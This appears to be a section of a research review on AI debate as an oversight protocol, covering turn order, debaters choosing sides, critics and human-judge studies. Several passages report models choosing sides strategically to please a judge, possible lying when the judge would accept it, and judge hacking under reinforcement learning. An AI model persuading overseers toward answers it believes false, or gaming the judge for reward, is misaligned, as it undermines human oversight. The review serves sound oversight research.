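A researcher can swap the two speeches within each round of a simultaneous debate, because neither replies to the other. In round two, both speeches must still come after both openings, so that the judge has already read what they reply to. A sequential debate stops making sense if the second speaker's replies come first.

For their sequential debates, Carro and colleagues (2025) could only repeat the debate with the other model opening. This is fairer to both models, but they write new speeches, so a different verdict may come from different arguments as well as the order.

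Whether swapping the order of the answers is worth doing depends on how the experiment was set up. Suppose that in 100 debates, a judge picks the true answer in 60 regardless of order, the false answer in 15 regardless of order, and whichever answer comes first in the other 25.

| Presentation | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answer always first | 85% |
| Correct answer always second | 60% |
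| Random order | 72.5% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 72.5% |

According to Kenton and colleagues, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they used only one order, so a positional bias would have distorted their accuracy figures if they had not also tested the reverse order. Kenton and colleagues randomized the order instead. With random order, testing both orders did not significantly change average accuracy and slightly reduced its variance, but required twice as much judging. They conclude that randomizing is enough. They generated new debates for the reverse order, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of position in the transcript.

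Randomizing the order corrects the average but not the individual verdicts. In the example, position still decides 25 of the 100 debates, and a developer who sees one verdict per debate can't tell which ones. With two verdicts per debate, the developer can identify these 25 because their verdicts disagree. A second verdict could be worth the extra judging if each verdict also serves as a reward.

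Carro and colleagues (2026) chose simultaneous debate because they had found a bias towards the second speaker in their earlier experiment. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated pairs of claims about science and technology, one true and one false, and the judges saw the speeches in both orders. Each judge picked a claim before and after reading the debate.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
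|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma were statistically significant, so removing the average effect of position did not make debate reliably helpful, at least for judges that often knew the answer already. Gemma's result is close to chance. A judge would score about 50% over both orders if it always chose the same position or if it guessed at random, so separate figures for the two orders are needed to tell positional bias from confusion.

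### Timing when the speakers are trying to agree

A debater has to keep defending its own side, so hearing the opponent first gives it something to attack. In a discussion where participants may change their minds, a speaker who hears the others first can also adopt their view.

Carro and colleagues (2026) had panels of three or seven model judges read a debate and then discuss the question for three rounds. Earlier instructions had led some judges to start with a true belief about the general topic and others with a false one. In each round, all the judges wrote simultaneously. The researchers reversed the order of the statements between the first two rounds so that no judge always appeared early or late.

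The judges still tended to conform. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges who disagreed with the other two after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, these figures were 54% and 5%. The discussion then reduced the accuracy of the panel's decision from 49% to 44%, while panels that voted without discussion were right 54% of the time.

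Judges with the correct answer did not resist this pressure any better than judges with the false one. When the panel did not have to reach a consensus, minority judges gave up a correct answer 26% of the time and switched from a false answer to the correct one 18% of the time. In panels that mixed different models and personas, these percentages were 19% and 26%, so discussion was more likely to correct a dissenter than to mislead one.

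These experiments did not test panels whose judges speak in turn, but the results suggest how speaking order could matter. If the judges spoke one after another, the first two could form a majority before the third gave an opinion, and the order might then determine the panel's final answer. When the judges make their first statements simultaneously, each must commit to an answer before seeing which one is popular.

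## Experiments in which debaters choose their side

To win, a debater should defend whichever answer the judge is more likely to accept, which may not be the true one. Experiments with untrained debaters have tested parts of this prediction. In the oldest experiment, the lying debater could choose which of several wrong answers to defend. In later experiments, researchers treated a model's ordinary answer as its choice of side, asked models which side they would rather defend, or let a critic decide whether to disagree.

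### Committing to a lie in advance

The image experiment by Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two players saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only four or six pixels. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel from the pen strokes. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the player arguing for the wrong digit could pick misleading ones.

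A search program chose each move for the untrained players by trying 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would react. This approximates perfect play against a known judge. The judge had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels and 48.2% from four.

The liar could argue for any of the nine wrong digits, and the researchers tried two rules for when it had to settle on one:

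- Without commitment, the judge considers all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one.
- With commitment, the liar names its digit before the first pixel, and the judge compares only that digit with the true one.

Under the commitment rule, the program played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any of them succeeded. The honest player's win rate, which here equals judge accuracy, was still much higher with commitment:

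| Pixels shown | Who moves first | Without commitment | With commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment helps because the honest player has to rule out only one wrong digit. Suppose the image shows a 4. Without commitment, the liar can first make it look like a 9, then switch to a 7 if the honest player's pixels count against the 9. A liar who has committed to the 9 can't switch, so the honest player can use all its pixels to distinguish a 4 from a 9.

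Commitment also made turn order matter much less. With four pixels, the honest player gained 17.4 percentage points by moving second when the liar had not committed, but only 2.9 points when it had. With six pixels, the gain fell from 14.1 points to 3.0. Seeing the opponent's latest move seems to help less once both sides have fixed what they are arguing for. Later experiments with language models nearly always fix the two answers before the first speech, which may be one reason turn order had little effect on judge accuracy in some of them.

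Most successful lies involved a few easily confused digits, with the liar passing off a 5 as an 8, for example, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is partly because the rules let players reveal only pixels from the strokes. An honest player therefore couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

The researchers fixed one player as honest, so the experiment does not show whether a debater would choose to tell the truth. They reason that if the honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to play perfectly would become honest. With six pixels and commitment, the honest player beats every liar on about 89% of images. On the other 11%, at least one lie beats the truth, so a debater free to choose would have a reason to tell that lie.

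### Using a model's ordinary answer as its choice

Kenton and colleagues (2024) created their open debates by relabelling debates in which the sides had been assigned. They treated the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly as the protagonist's choice. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which the consultant's assigned answer matched its direct answer. The model's direct answers were correct on 88% of questions with a source article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

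Relabelling a debate does not change its speeches or its verdict, so overall judge accuracy is the same in open debate as in assigned debate. Relabelling is useful because it shows how judges respond when a capable model is mistaken.

In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, judges agreed with the protagonist less often than they had with the consultant, so they were slightly less accurate when the model had chosen correctly but much more accurate when it had chosen wrongly.

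Whether the exchange improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. If c is the share of correct choices, open debate does better than open consultancy only when

(1 − c) × (accuracy gained on wrong choices) > c × (accuracy lost on right choices)

For example, suppose the model is right 84% of the time, and debate raises accuracy on wrong choices by 25 points but lowers it on right ones by 5. The gain adds 4.0 points to overall accuracy and the loss subtracts 4.2, so debate comes out slightly behind. The more often the model is right, the larger the gain on its mistakes has to be:

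| Questions | Correct choices | Points gained on wrong choices needed per point lost on right ones | Overall judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text with an article | 88% | 7.3 | Higher in open consultancy |
| Other text | 84% | 5.3 | About equal for the strongest judge; higher in open consultancy for weaker ones |
| Images | 71% | 2.4 | About equal |

Two protocols with the same overall accuracy can differ in how well they reward right choices. Suppose a judge upholds 90% of a consultant's choices, whether right or wrong, but in debate upholds 85% of right choices and 65% of wrong ones. If the model is right 84% of the time, overall accuracy is about 77% under both protocols. But choosing correctly raises the protagonist's chance of reward in debate by 20 percentage points and doesn't change the consultant's. Kenton and colleagues therefore regard open debate as less likely to amplify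 a model's mistakes.

A judge's low accuracy on wrong choices may be due to harder questions rather than an especially persuasive consultant. The questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro gets wrong are probably harder than average, so a weaker judge is likely to struggle with them too. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is why judges resisted wrong answers better in assigned consultancy, where the consultant also had to defend wrong answers to easy questions. Comparing open debate with open consultancy avoids this problem because both use the same questions.

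Roger noticed that in the first version of these results, weak judges were less accurate than they would have been if they had simply trusted the consultant. Kenton and colleagues looked for bugs and found that they had used the judge model's answer instead of the consultant's to decide which side counted as chosen. Correcting this raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly that of the consultant, as one would expect from judges who usually defer. The second version of the paper uses the debater model's own answers.

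Roger also objected that the design can't show what a trained debater would choose. A model trained to be convincing might learn to defend an answer that it would reject if asked directly. Roger suggested training a consultant that chooses its own side to see whether this happens. He thought adding a small reward for bad answers would make the test even better. If the consultant still chose the truth, the result would reflect a clear advantage for honesty in that setting rather than luck.

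A version that needs less compute would sample eight arguments for each answer and submit the one the judge finds most convincing. Roger considers this somewhat unrealistic because it gives the consultant perfect knowledge of how the judge will react, including quirks that current models could not predict.

Kenton and colleagues collected indirect evidence about which side a debater would do better to choose. They ran simultaneous debates with assigned sides and one speech per debater, using five debaters: four different models and a best-of-four version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They calculated separate persuasiveness ratings for each debater when it defended correct and incorrect answers, and all five were more persuasive with correct answers. A debater that had to either always tell the truth or always lie would therefore do better to tell the truth. But a debater that chooses question by question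 could still lie when the judge is likely to accept it, and the average ratings don't show how often that would be.

The advantage of defending the correct answer did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive. It increased slightly on questions that came with an article, but showed no clear trend on other text questions. Khan and colleagues had found a clearer increase on reading comprehension questions. The increase may therefore depend on debaters having a text to quote.

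### Choosing a side for a described judge

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing strategic choice in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, because they told the models that the goal was to convince the judge. Before both consultancies and sequential debates, the models read a description of the judge and then chose a side.

The researchers treated the most common of five answers as a model's own view, and described a judge likely to disagree with that view. In one example, a model put doing one's duty ahead of punishing a wrongdoer, so they described the judge as a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice.

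When given such a description of the judge, the models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely departed from their own views when asked the same question without it. The difference was statistically significant in both debate and consultancy (p < 0.0001).

Facing an opponent had no consistent effect on these choices. If models expected an opponent to expose a position they didn't hold, they should have switched less often in debate than in consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did, but o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debate.

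The experiment shows that prompted models will choose a side strategically if they know what the judge is like. The models were told to win, so the result doesn't show that training would produce the same behaviour. But a model trained on thousands of verdicts from one judge may learn that judge's leanings without reading a description of them.

It is less clear why the models kept to their own views when they knew nothing about the judge. They may have expected those views to be the most convincing, or their earlier training may have made them reluctant to argue for anything else. Either way, the result suggests that using a model's ordinary answer in place of its choice in a debate, as Kenton and colleagues did, probably works fairly well for a prompted model that knows nothing about its judge, and much less well for one that knows something about its judge.

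### Whether arguing one's own view wins

All four models in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were more persuasive when they defended their own views. The researchers treated each model as two players, one arguing for its view and one against it, and the first always had the higher Elo rating. In the sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost as persuasive as o3 when both defended their own views, but its overall rating was much lower because it did worse when arguing against them.

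Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, if lying means defending something one doesn't believe. There is another possible explanation, which is that the models and the judge tended to agree. Many of the questions had a conventional answer, such as whether a personal trainer should exaggerate their qualifications. Across the 24 verdicts on each question in the simultaneous debates, the judge gave its more frequent answer 84.5% of the time on average. Suppose a model's view matches the judge's preferred answer on 90% of questions, and that believing a position has no effect on how well the model argues for it. The model's own side then wins

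0.9 × 0.845 + 0.1 × 0.155 ≈ 78%

of the time. The 90% is an assumption, but it shows that a large advantage could arise without any difference in the quality of the arguments.

A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by taking questions on which two models disagree and having both models defend the same position against the same opponent. If the advantage comes only from the judge's preference, the model that holds the position should win about as often as the other, after adjusting for general skill.

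Consultants also won more often when arguing for their own views, whether they chose the side or were assigned it. This suggests that which side they argue matters more than whether they chose it, though Carro and colleagues leave open how choosing a side affects win rates. The debaters read the judge description before writing their opening speeches, but the real judge never saw it. A debater who switched sides to please the described judge may therefore have chosen a side that the real judge disliked, and debaters may also have aimed their arguments at the wrong audience.

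However, when Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that a debater had written for and against its own view on the same question, it more often preferred the argument against the debater's view for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). GPT-5-chat did not know who had written the arguments or which view the writer held. The arguments against the debater's view were also slightly more aggressive.

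Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and can lead to more elaborate accounts, as studies of people have found, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI. They also ask how much the evaluator's own views affected its ratings. Another possibility is that the unconventional side of a moral question needs more explanation than the conventional side, which can rely on a familiar rule.

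These ratings matter for how a developer might reward debaters. In these experiments, rewarding wins would have favoured the models' own views, while rewarding clear, well-supported speeches would have favoured the opposite side. When debaters choose their side, a judge who mistakes polished speech for evidence could push them towards positions they would otherwise reject.

### Letting the critic agree

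The experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues both required the second debater to oppose the first. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* removes this requirement. A proposer writes its own answer to a problem, and a critic reads the answer and declares whether it agrees. In the full version, both then give two speeches defending their positions, speaking simultaneously in each round. The judge then decides whether the proposer's answer is correct.

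The experiment used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from examples and draw the resulting grid exactly. The same model played proposer and critic, and a weaker model judged. All three could see the problem and the proposed answer, so the judge did not depend on the debaters for hidden information.

The baseline was open consultancy, and the researchers measured the judge by macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculated

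F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and averaged the two results. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that always agrees with the proposer. If 74% of proposals are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 74%. Its F1 is 0.85 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.43.

Debate produced a large gain in macro-F1 over open consultancy for three pairs of models and no significant gain for the other two. The table below gives the differences in points on a 100-point scale. The gain from the critic's opening is the difference in macro-F1 between a judge who sees the answer and that opening and a judge who sees only the answer. The gain from the full debate is measured against a full consultancy.

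| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic's opening | Gain from the full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 | −0.2 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic's opening accounted for nearly all of the benefit. On 94–99% of problems, judges who saw only the opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate. The later speeches might still be useful in training, which the experiment did not cover.

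On the programming problems, the researchers also tried two consultants who each defended their own answer without seeing the other's. Compared with using one consultant, using two made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. The critic seems to have helped because it checked the proposer's answer, whereas the second consultant only argued for its own.

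### What the critic's agreement adds

The critic could help a judge by objecting to a wrong answer or by endorsing a right one. The next table shows how its opening changed the percentage of answers that the judge accepted, again in percentage points:

| Debaters and judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in the gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +1.8 | −35.0 | +36.8 |
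| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +12.3 | −20.5 | +32.8 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +33.3 | +8.5 | +24.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +0.9 | +4.5 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | +3.4 | −0.6 | +4.0 |

With the larger Qwen judge and Gemini 3 Flash, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. It might give an input that would make a program fail, or point out that the proposer's rule for a puzzle didn't fit one of the grids. The judge could check either objection without solving the whole problem.

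Opus 4.5 had the opposite weakness. It could solve only 29% of the puzzles by itself, and tended to reject right answers from the stronger model. The critic's opening made it accept far more right answers and a few more wrong ones. The critic could endorse an answer it thought was right, which an antagonist who always has to object could not have done.

This doesn't establish that a critic who is free to agree is better than one who must disagree, because the researchers did not run the same problems with both. The results also can't be compared directly with those of Kenton and colleagues, who used different models, questions and measures. A direct test would keep the proposer's answers fixed and vary only whether the critic may agree.

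### When judges use the critic's objections

A judge may not use a correct objection even when it is in the transcript. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 assigned debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge picked the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical mistake, and the losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* identifies two conditions that held in the three pairs where debate helped and failed in the other two:

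- The critic has to be better at recognising correct answers than the judge is when it sees only the answer.
- The judge has to check the critic's claims, and not merely summarise them.

In all five pairs, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but that isn't enough to make a model useful to a judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at recognising correct answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better, so neither could help its judge much.

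The researchers also reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that benefited did so in 78–100% of cases, depending on the format. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases in consultancy, but only 31% in debate and 16% with the critic's opening alone. A critic seems to have replaced some of this judge's own checking without offering anything better.

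The researchers acknowledge that, with only five pairs of models, these conditions are a hypothesis that fits the results. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show whether one alone would be enough. The models in the successful pairs were also generally more capable, which might explain both the critics' accuracy and the judges' checking. The tests could have missed a gain smaller than about 3 to 5 points in the two pairs that showed no benefit.

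In the successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so the judge was about as reliable as the critic. This is useful if the critic is trying to be right. Training had not rewarded these critics for winning. A critic that gained by misleading the judge might exploit the judge's reliance on it, even if it was free to agree.

The size of the benefit also depended on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example before deciding. In some debates where both debaters correctly agreed that an answer was right, the judge invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake in it, and overruled them. The researchers then removed these instructions and also tried a judge as large as the debaters. They reused the debates from the larger Qwen pair and changed only the judging:

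| Judge | Prompt | Macro-F1, open consultancy | Macro-F1, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 |

With the smaller judge, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points under the original prompt to 7.3 under the simpler one, and the researchers treat the lower figure as the more reliable estimate. With the larger judge, the advantage was about 3 points under the original prompt and 2 under the simpler one. Debate scores barely changed across the four combinations of judge and prompt, while consultancy scores rose as the judge became better at checking answers without a critic.

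## Evidence from human judges

The comparisons of turn order described so far all used model judges. No published study appears to have shown people both simultaneous and sequential debates on the same questions, or debates in which an AI picked its side in order to win. Studies with human judges show how well particular formats work, and one tested how people treat an answer the AI chose itself.

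### Early debates with one or two speeches

The first results, reported in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), were discouraging. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the text saw both arguments and could skim the text briefly. The arguments did not make them more accurate.

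One possible reason was that the debaters didn't reply to each other's arguments. For a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), the researchers hired ten professional writers to add rebuttals. Each writer saw both opening arguments and rebutted one of them, so the format resembles two rounds of simultaneous debate. Judges had up to five minutes with the text for each judgment.

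The comparison group, which saw the same quotations without the arguments, was right 74.8% of the time. Judges who also read the arguments were right 72.8% of the time after the openings and 72.2% after the rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, both groups had about 4.9 right answers for each wrong one.

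This was a hard test of the arguments, because the comparison group already had the quotations and some access to the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that judges who can skim the text may pay little attention to what the debaters write. If so, changing the turn order would not have helped much either.

### Simultaneous openings, then speeches in turn

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* used questions from the same collection but hid the text, a science-fiction story, from the judge, who could see only what the debaters quoted. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

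The debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously. The judge then commented or asked questions, debater A replied, and debater B replied after reading A's speech. These rounds repeated until the judge chose to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round.

The researchers settled on this mixture after pilot debates. They gave two reasons for simultaneous openings:

- The first speaker can't frame the whole debate.
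- A dishonest debater has to invent a convincing story without the honest one's argument to work from.

The researchers switched to having debaters speak in turn because this kept the debate to one line of argument and was easier for the judge to follow. They based these design decisions on experience and did not measure the effect of either one on accuracy.

In sequential debates between people, a judge could also have guessed who was lying from the delay, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write. The researchers therefore showed the judge A's speech only once B had finished too.

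Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human experts, with 78% accuracy for debate and 80% for consultancy. Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. The four sets of results did not all come from the same months or the same participants, but the difference between human debate and human consultancy remained just significant after adjusting for who was judging (p = 0.049).

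Letting the judge decide when to end the debate reduces the advantage of speaking last. B doesn't know which speech will be the last, so saving a new claim for the end is risky. A judge who finds the claim suspicious can also ask A about it.

This protection fails if the judge stops too soon. Judges had stopped after the opening statements in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, so neither debater had replied to the other. In another 8%, they had changed their minds and stopped at once, before the debaters could respond to their new reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring another round in both situations.

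In any debate that went beyond the openings, B spoke after A and so finished one reply ahead, regardless of the number of rounds. The researchers assigned the answers to A and B at random, so any advantage for B would largely cancel out of the 84%. They also released the debates, so someone could count B's wins. B would need to win about 90 of the 154 debates for the result to stand out from chance, and debates that ended after the openings couldn't be used to measure the effect of the extra reply.

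### Simultaneous speeches throughout

Khan and colleagues used similar questions and also hid the story, but their debaters were two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. Each copy submitted the most persuasive of 16 drafts, and the two spoke simultaneously in all three rounds. People were right 88% of the time after reading these debates, 78% with a consultant, and 60% with only the question and the two answers.

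Some judges could comment and ask questions after each round, while others read a finished transcript. Accuracy with debate was the same for both groups. This surprised the researchers, since a judge who asks questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. In the New York University team's pilots, by contrast, debates without judge questions confused both judges and debaters. But the debaters in those pilots decided when to stop, and they often stopped too early because the honest debater overestimated how clear their case was.

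Judges were more accurate when they were more confident. For debates without questions from the judge, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, which left 65% of the questions debated and raised accuracy to 94%. The most common reason for a wrong verdict was a weak argument from the debater with the right answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations, and it is not clear that a different turn order would fix this.

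### Debates about unfamiliar science

In the newest study, which has no hidden text, Carro and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror-image molecules and the history of supersonic passenger flight. In the main debate experiment, each person read one debate like those the model judges had read, with three simultaneous speeches of up to 100 words per side. They chose between the true claim and the false one before and after reading the debate.

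Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = .028). With a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

The gain from debate is uncertain. The percentages come from 92 people in the debate experiment and 80 in the consultancy experiment. The debate group happened to start below 50%, so its accuracy would tend to rise towards 50% on a second answer even if everyone were guessing. With 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than chance. The 9-point difference between the two groups' final scores could also easily be due to chance.

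Another experiment gives stronger evidence that people learned something. Participants first read a debate alone, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, although this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The pooled accuracy of these participants and the first group, more than 200 people in total, was 61.3%, which is clearly above chance. Discussing the debate in small groups afterwards did not improve the second group's accuracy, which was then 62.2%. A vote weighted by each person's confidence was slightly more accurate, at 65.3%.

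Each person read a single debate, so nobody saw the same speeches in both orders. But the researchers prepared every debate in both orders, so comparing people who read the true side first with those who read it second would measure positional bias in human judges.

### Why comparing the studies can't isolate timing

| Study | Timing | Debaters | What the judge could consult | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
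|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | Simultaneous | People | The text, for five minutes | 74.8%, quotations only | 72.2% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Simultaneous openings, then in turn | People | Debaters' quotations | 74%, consultancy | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Simultaneous openings, then in turn | GPT-4 | Debaters' quotations | 80%, consultancy | 78% |
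| Khan and colleagues | Simultaneous | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Debaters' quotations | 78%, consultancy | 88% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Simultaneous | Claude Opus 4.5 | Only the speeches | 48.8%, consultancy | 57.6% |

The 84% from partly sequential debates and the 88% from simultaneous ones both come from hard questions about hidden stories, but the apparent effect of timing depends on how the studies are compared. Simultaneous debate is 4 points ahead when the best result from each study is used, and 10 points ahead when only AI debaters are included. However, the 84% and the 88% are each 10 points above their own study's consultancy baseline, which would suggest that timing makes no difference.

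None of these comparisons isolates the effect of timing. The debaters in the two studies differed in skill, the judges came from different groups, and the judge decided when to end the debate in only one study. The questions also differed somewhat, because the New York University team kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context. Even without these differences, the 4-point gap would be smaller than the margin of error, which is about 6 points for an accuracy of 84% over 154 debates.

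A direct test would have the same debaters argue the same questions in both formats and assign judges to a format at random. If accuracy is around 84%, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires roughly 940 independent judgments per format, about as many as Khan and colleagues collected in their entire test phase. Detecting an advantage for the second speaker would take around 780 sequential debates if that speaker wins 55% of the time.

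### Reviewing an answer that the AI chose

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing choice of side with people. The AI gave the answer it would ordinarily give, and people had to decide whether it was right. The researchers call this open consultancy, but Roger's original proposal requires training the AI to pick the answer it can defend most convincingly, which they did not do.

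In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on surgery, two areas of law, and Lojban, a constructed language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that its answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

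GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, so accepting every answer would have worked about as well as doing the research. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose less than when the answer was right. Several explained that they trusted the AI more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

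An opponent might help by presenting the contradicting evidence that people failed to find themselves. A preliminary experiment tested a weak version of this idea with 192 people, who answered questions while chatting freely with GPT-3.5. Half of them also saw a one-turn debate, generated by the same model, with an argument for each answer. People without the debates were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, at 75%. People who saw the debates were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. The debates may have helped a little, but they did not make people more accurate than the model they were checking. Neither side replied to the other, so the experiment can't show how much an opponent who responds would help.

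Even a human-AI team that beats both of its members may not be checking anything. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and guesses the rest, while the AI is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question. Alone, the person scores 60%. By answering the familiar questions and accepting the AI's answer to the others, the person scores

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80%

without evaluating a single argument. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of an earlier success by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both people and the model alone. On the general-knowledge questions in that experiment, people who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model, and those who sent none did best.

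Open debate has the problem that the judge usually knows, or can guess, which answer the AI prefers. Assigned debate with random sides hides that preference. Recchia and colleagues know of no protocol that has beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The studies with human judges that favoured debate all compared it with consultants who had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

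### What experiments on trials suggest

Psychologists studied the order of arguments long before AI researchers did. In a 1972 mock-trial experiment, Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli found that the side presenting its case second had an advantage. In other experiments, people gave more weight to what they heard first.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, in a 1992 paper cited by Carro and colleagues, proposed that whether people favour earlier or later evidence depends partly on when they form their judgment. People who revise their opinion after each piece of evidence tend to give the latest piece too much weight, while those who judge only at the end may favour the earliest if there is little evidence and it is simple. More complex evidence can make them favour the latest instead. If this applies to debates, judges who state a probability after every round, as in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable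 Experts*, should be more inclined to favour the last speaker than judges who give one verdict on a short transcript.

The trial results may apply to the order in which speeches appear in a transcript, in both simultaneous and sequential debates. They are a poorer guide to the other advantages of speaking second, because a mock trial that presents the same evidence in different orders measures only the effect of position. In a sequential debate, the second debater also reads the first speech and can adapt to it. With human judges, the second-speaker advantage could therefore be larger than the trial experiments suggest, or it could disappear if judges discount an attack that the first debater had no chance to answer.

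Reading a debate is also unlike listening to a trial. Jurors have to remember what one side said while the other speaks, perhaps for days, whereas a judge can reread a thousand-word transcript. Debaters also alternate short speeches instead of each presenting a whole case. The New York University interface went further and listed all quotations in the order they appeared in the story, regardless of who quoted them or when.

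Surprise evidence is a problem in both trials and AI debates. Critics of adversarial trials complain of "trial by ambush", in which lawyers keep evidence secret until the other side has no time to prepare. AI debaters with the same source text can foresee which passages an opponent might use, but either debater can still hold back a misleading quotation until the closing speech.

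## Training runs: what debaters learn under each format

Most of the debaters described so far had not been trained to win debates, so they may not have learned to exploit turn order or a choice of side.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes many speeches, the judge's verdicts determine their scores, and each update makes the higher-scoring speeches more likely. *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can bring out behaviour that the original model almost never shows. Suppose one speech in 10,000 contains a trick that works on the judge. About one in 600 sets of 16 drafts will include it. But if each update raises the trick's odds by half, it will appear in about half of all speeches after 23 updates.

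Wells and colleagues also distinguish between a training run's starting point and the factors that keep shaping it. The starting point includes the debaters' prompts, and its influence may fade with enough training. Turn order and the reward rule affect the debaters throughout training, so a format that makes little difference to prompted models could matter much more to trained ones.

None of the four main training studies compares simultaneous with sequential speeches, or assigned with chosen answers. The two older studies use simultaneous speeches and assigned answers. In the two from 2026, the debaters speak in turn and the first speaker chooses the answer. Turn order and choice of side therefore changed together, along with the models and the tasks.

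### Early runs with assigned sides

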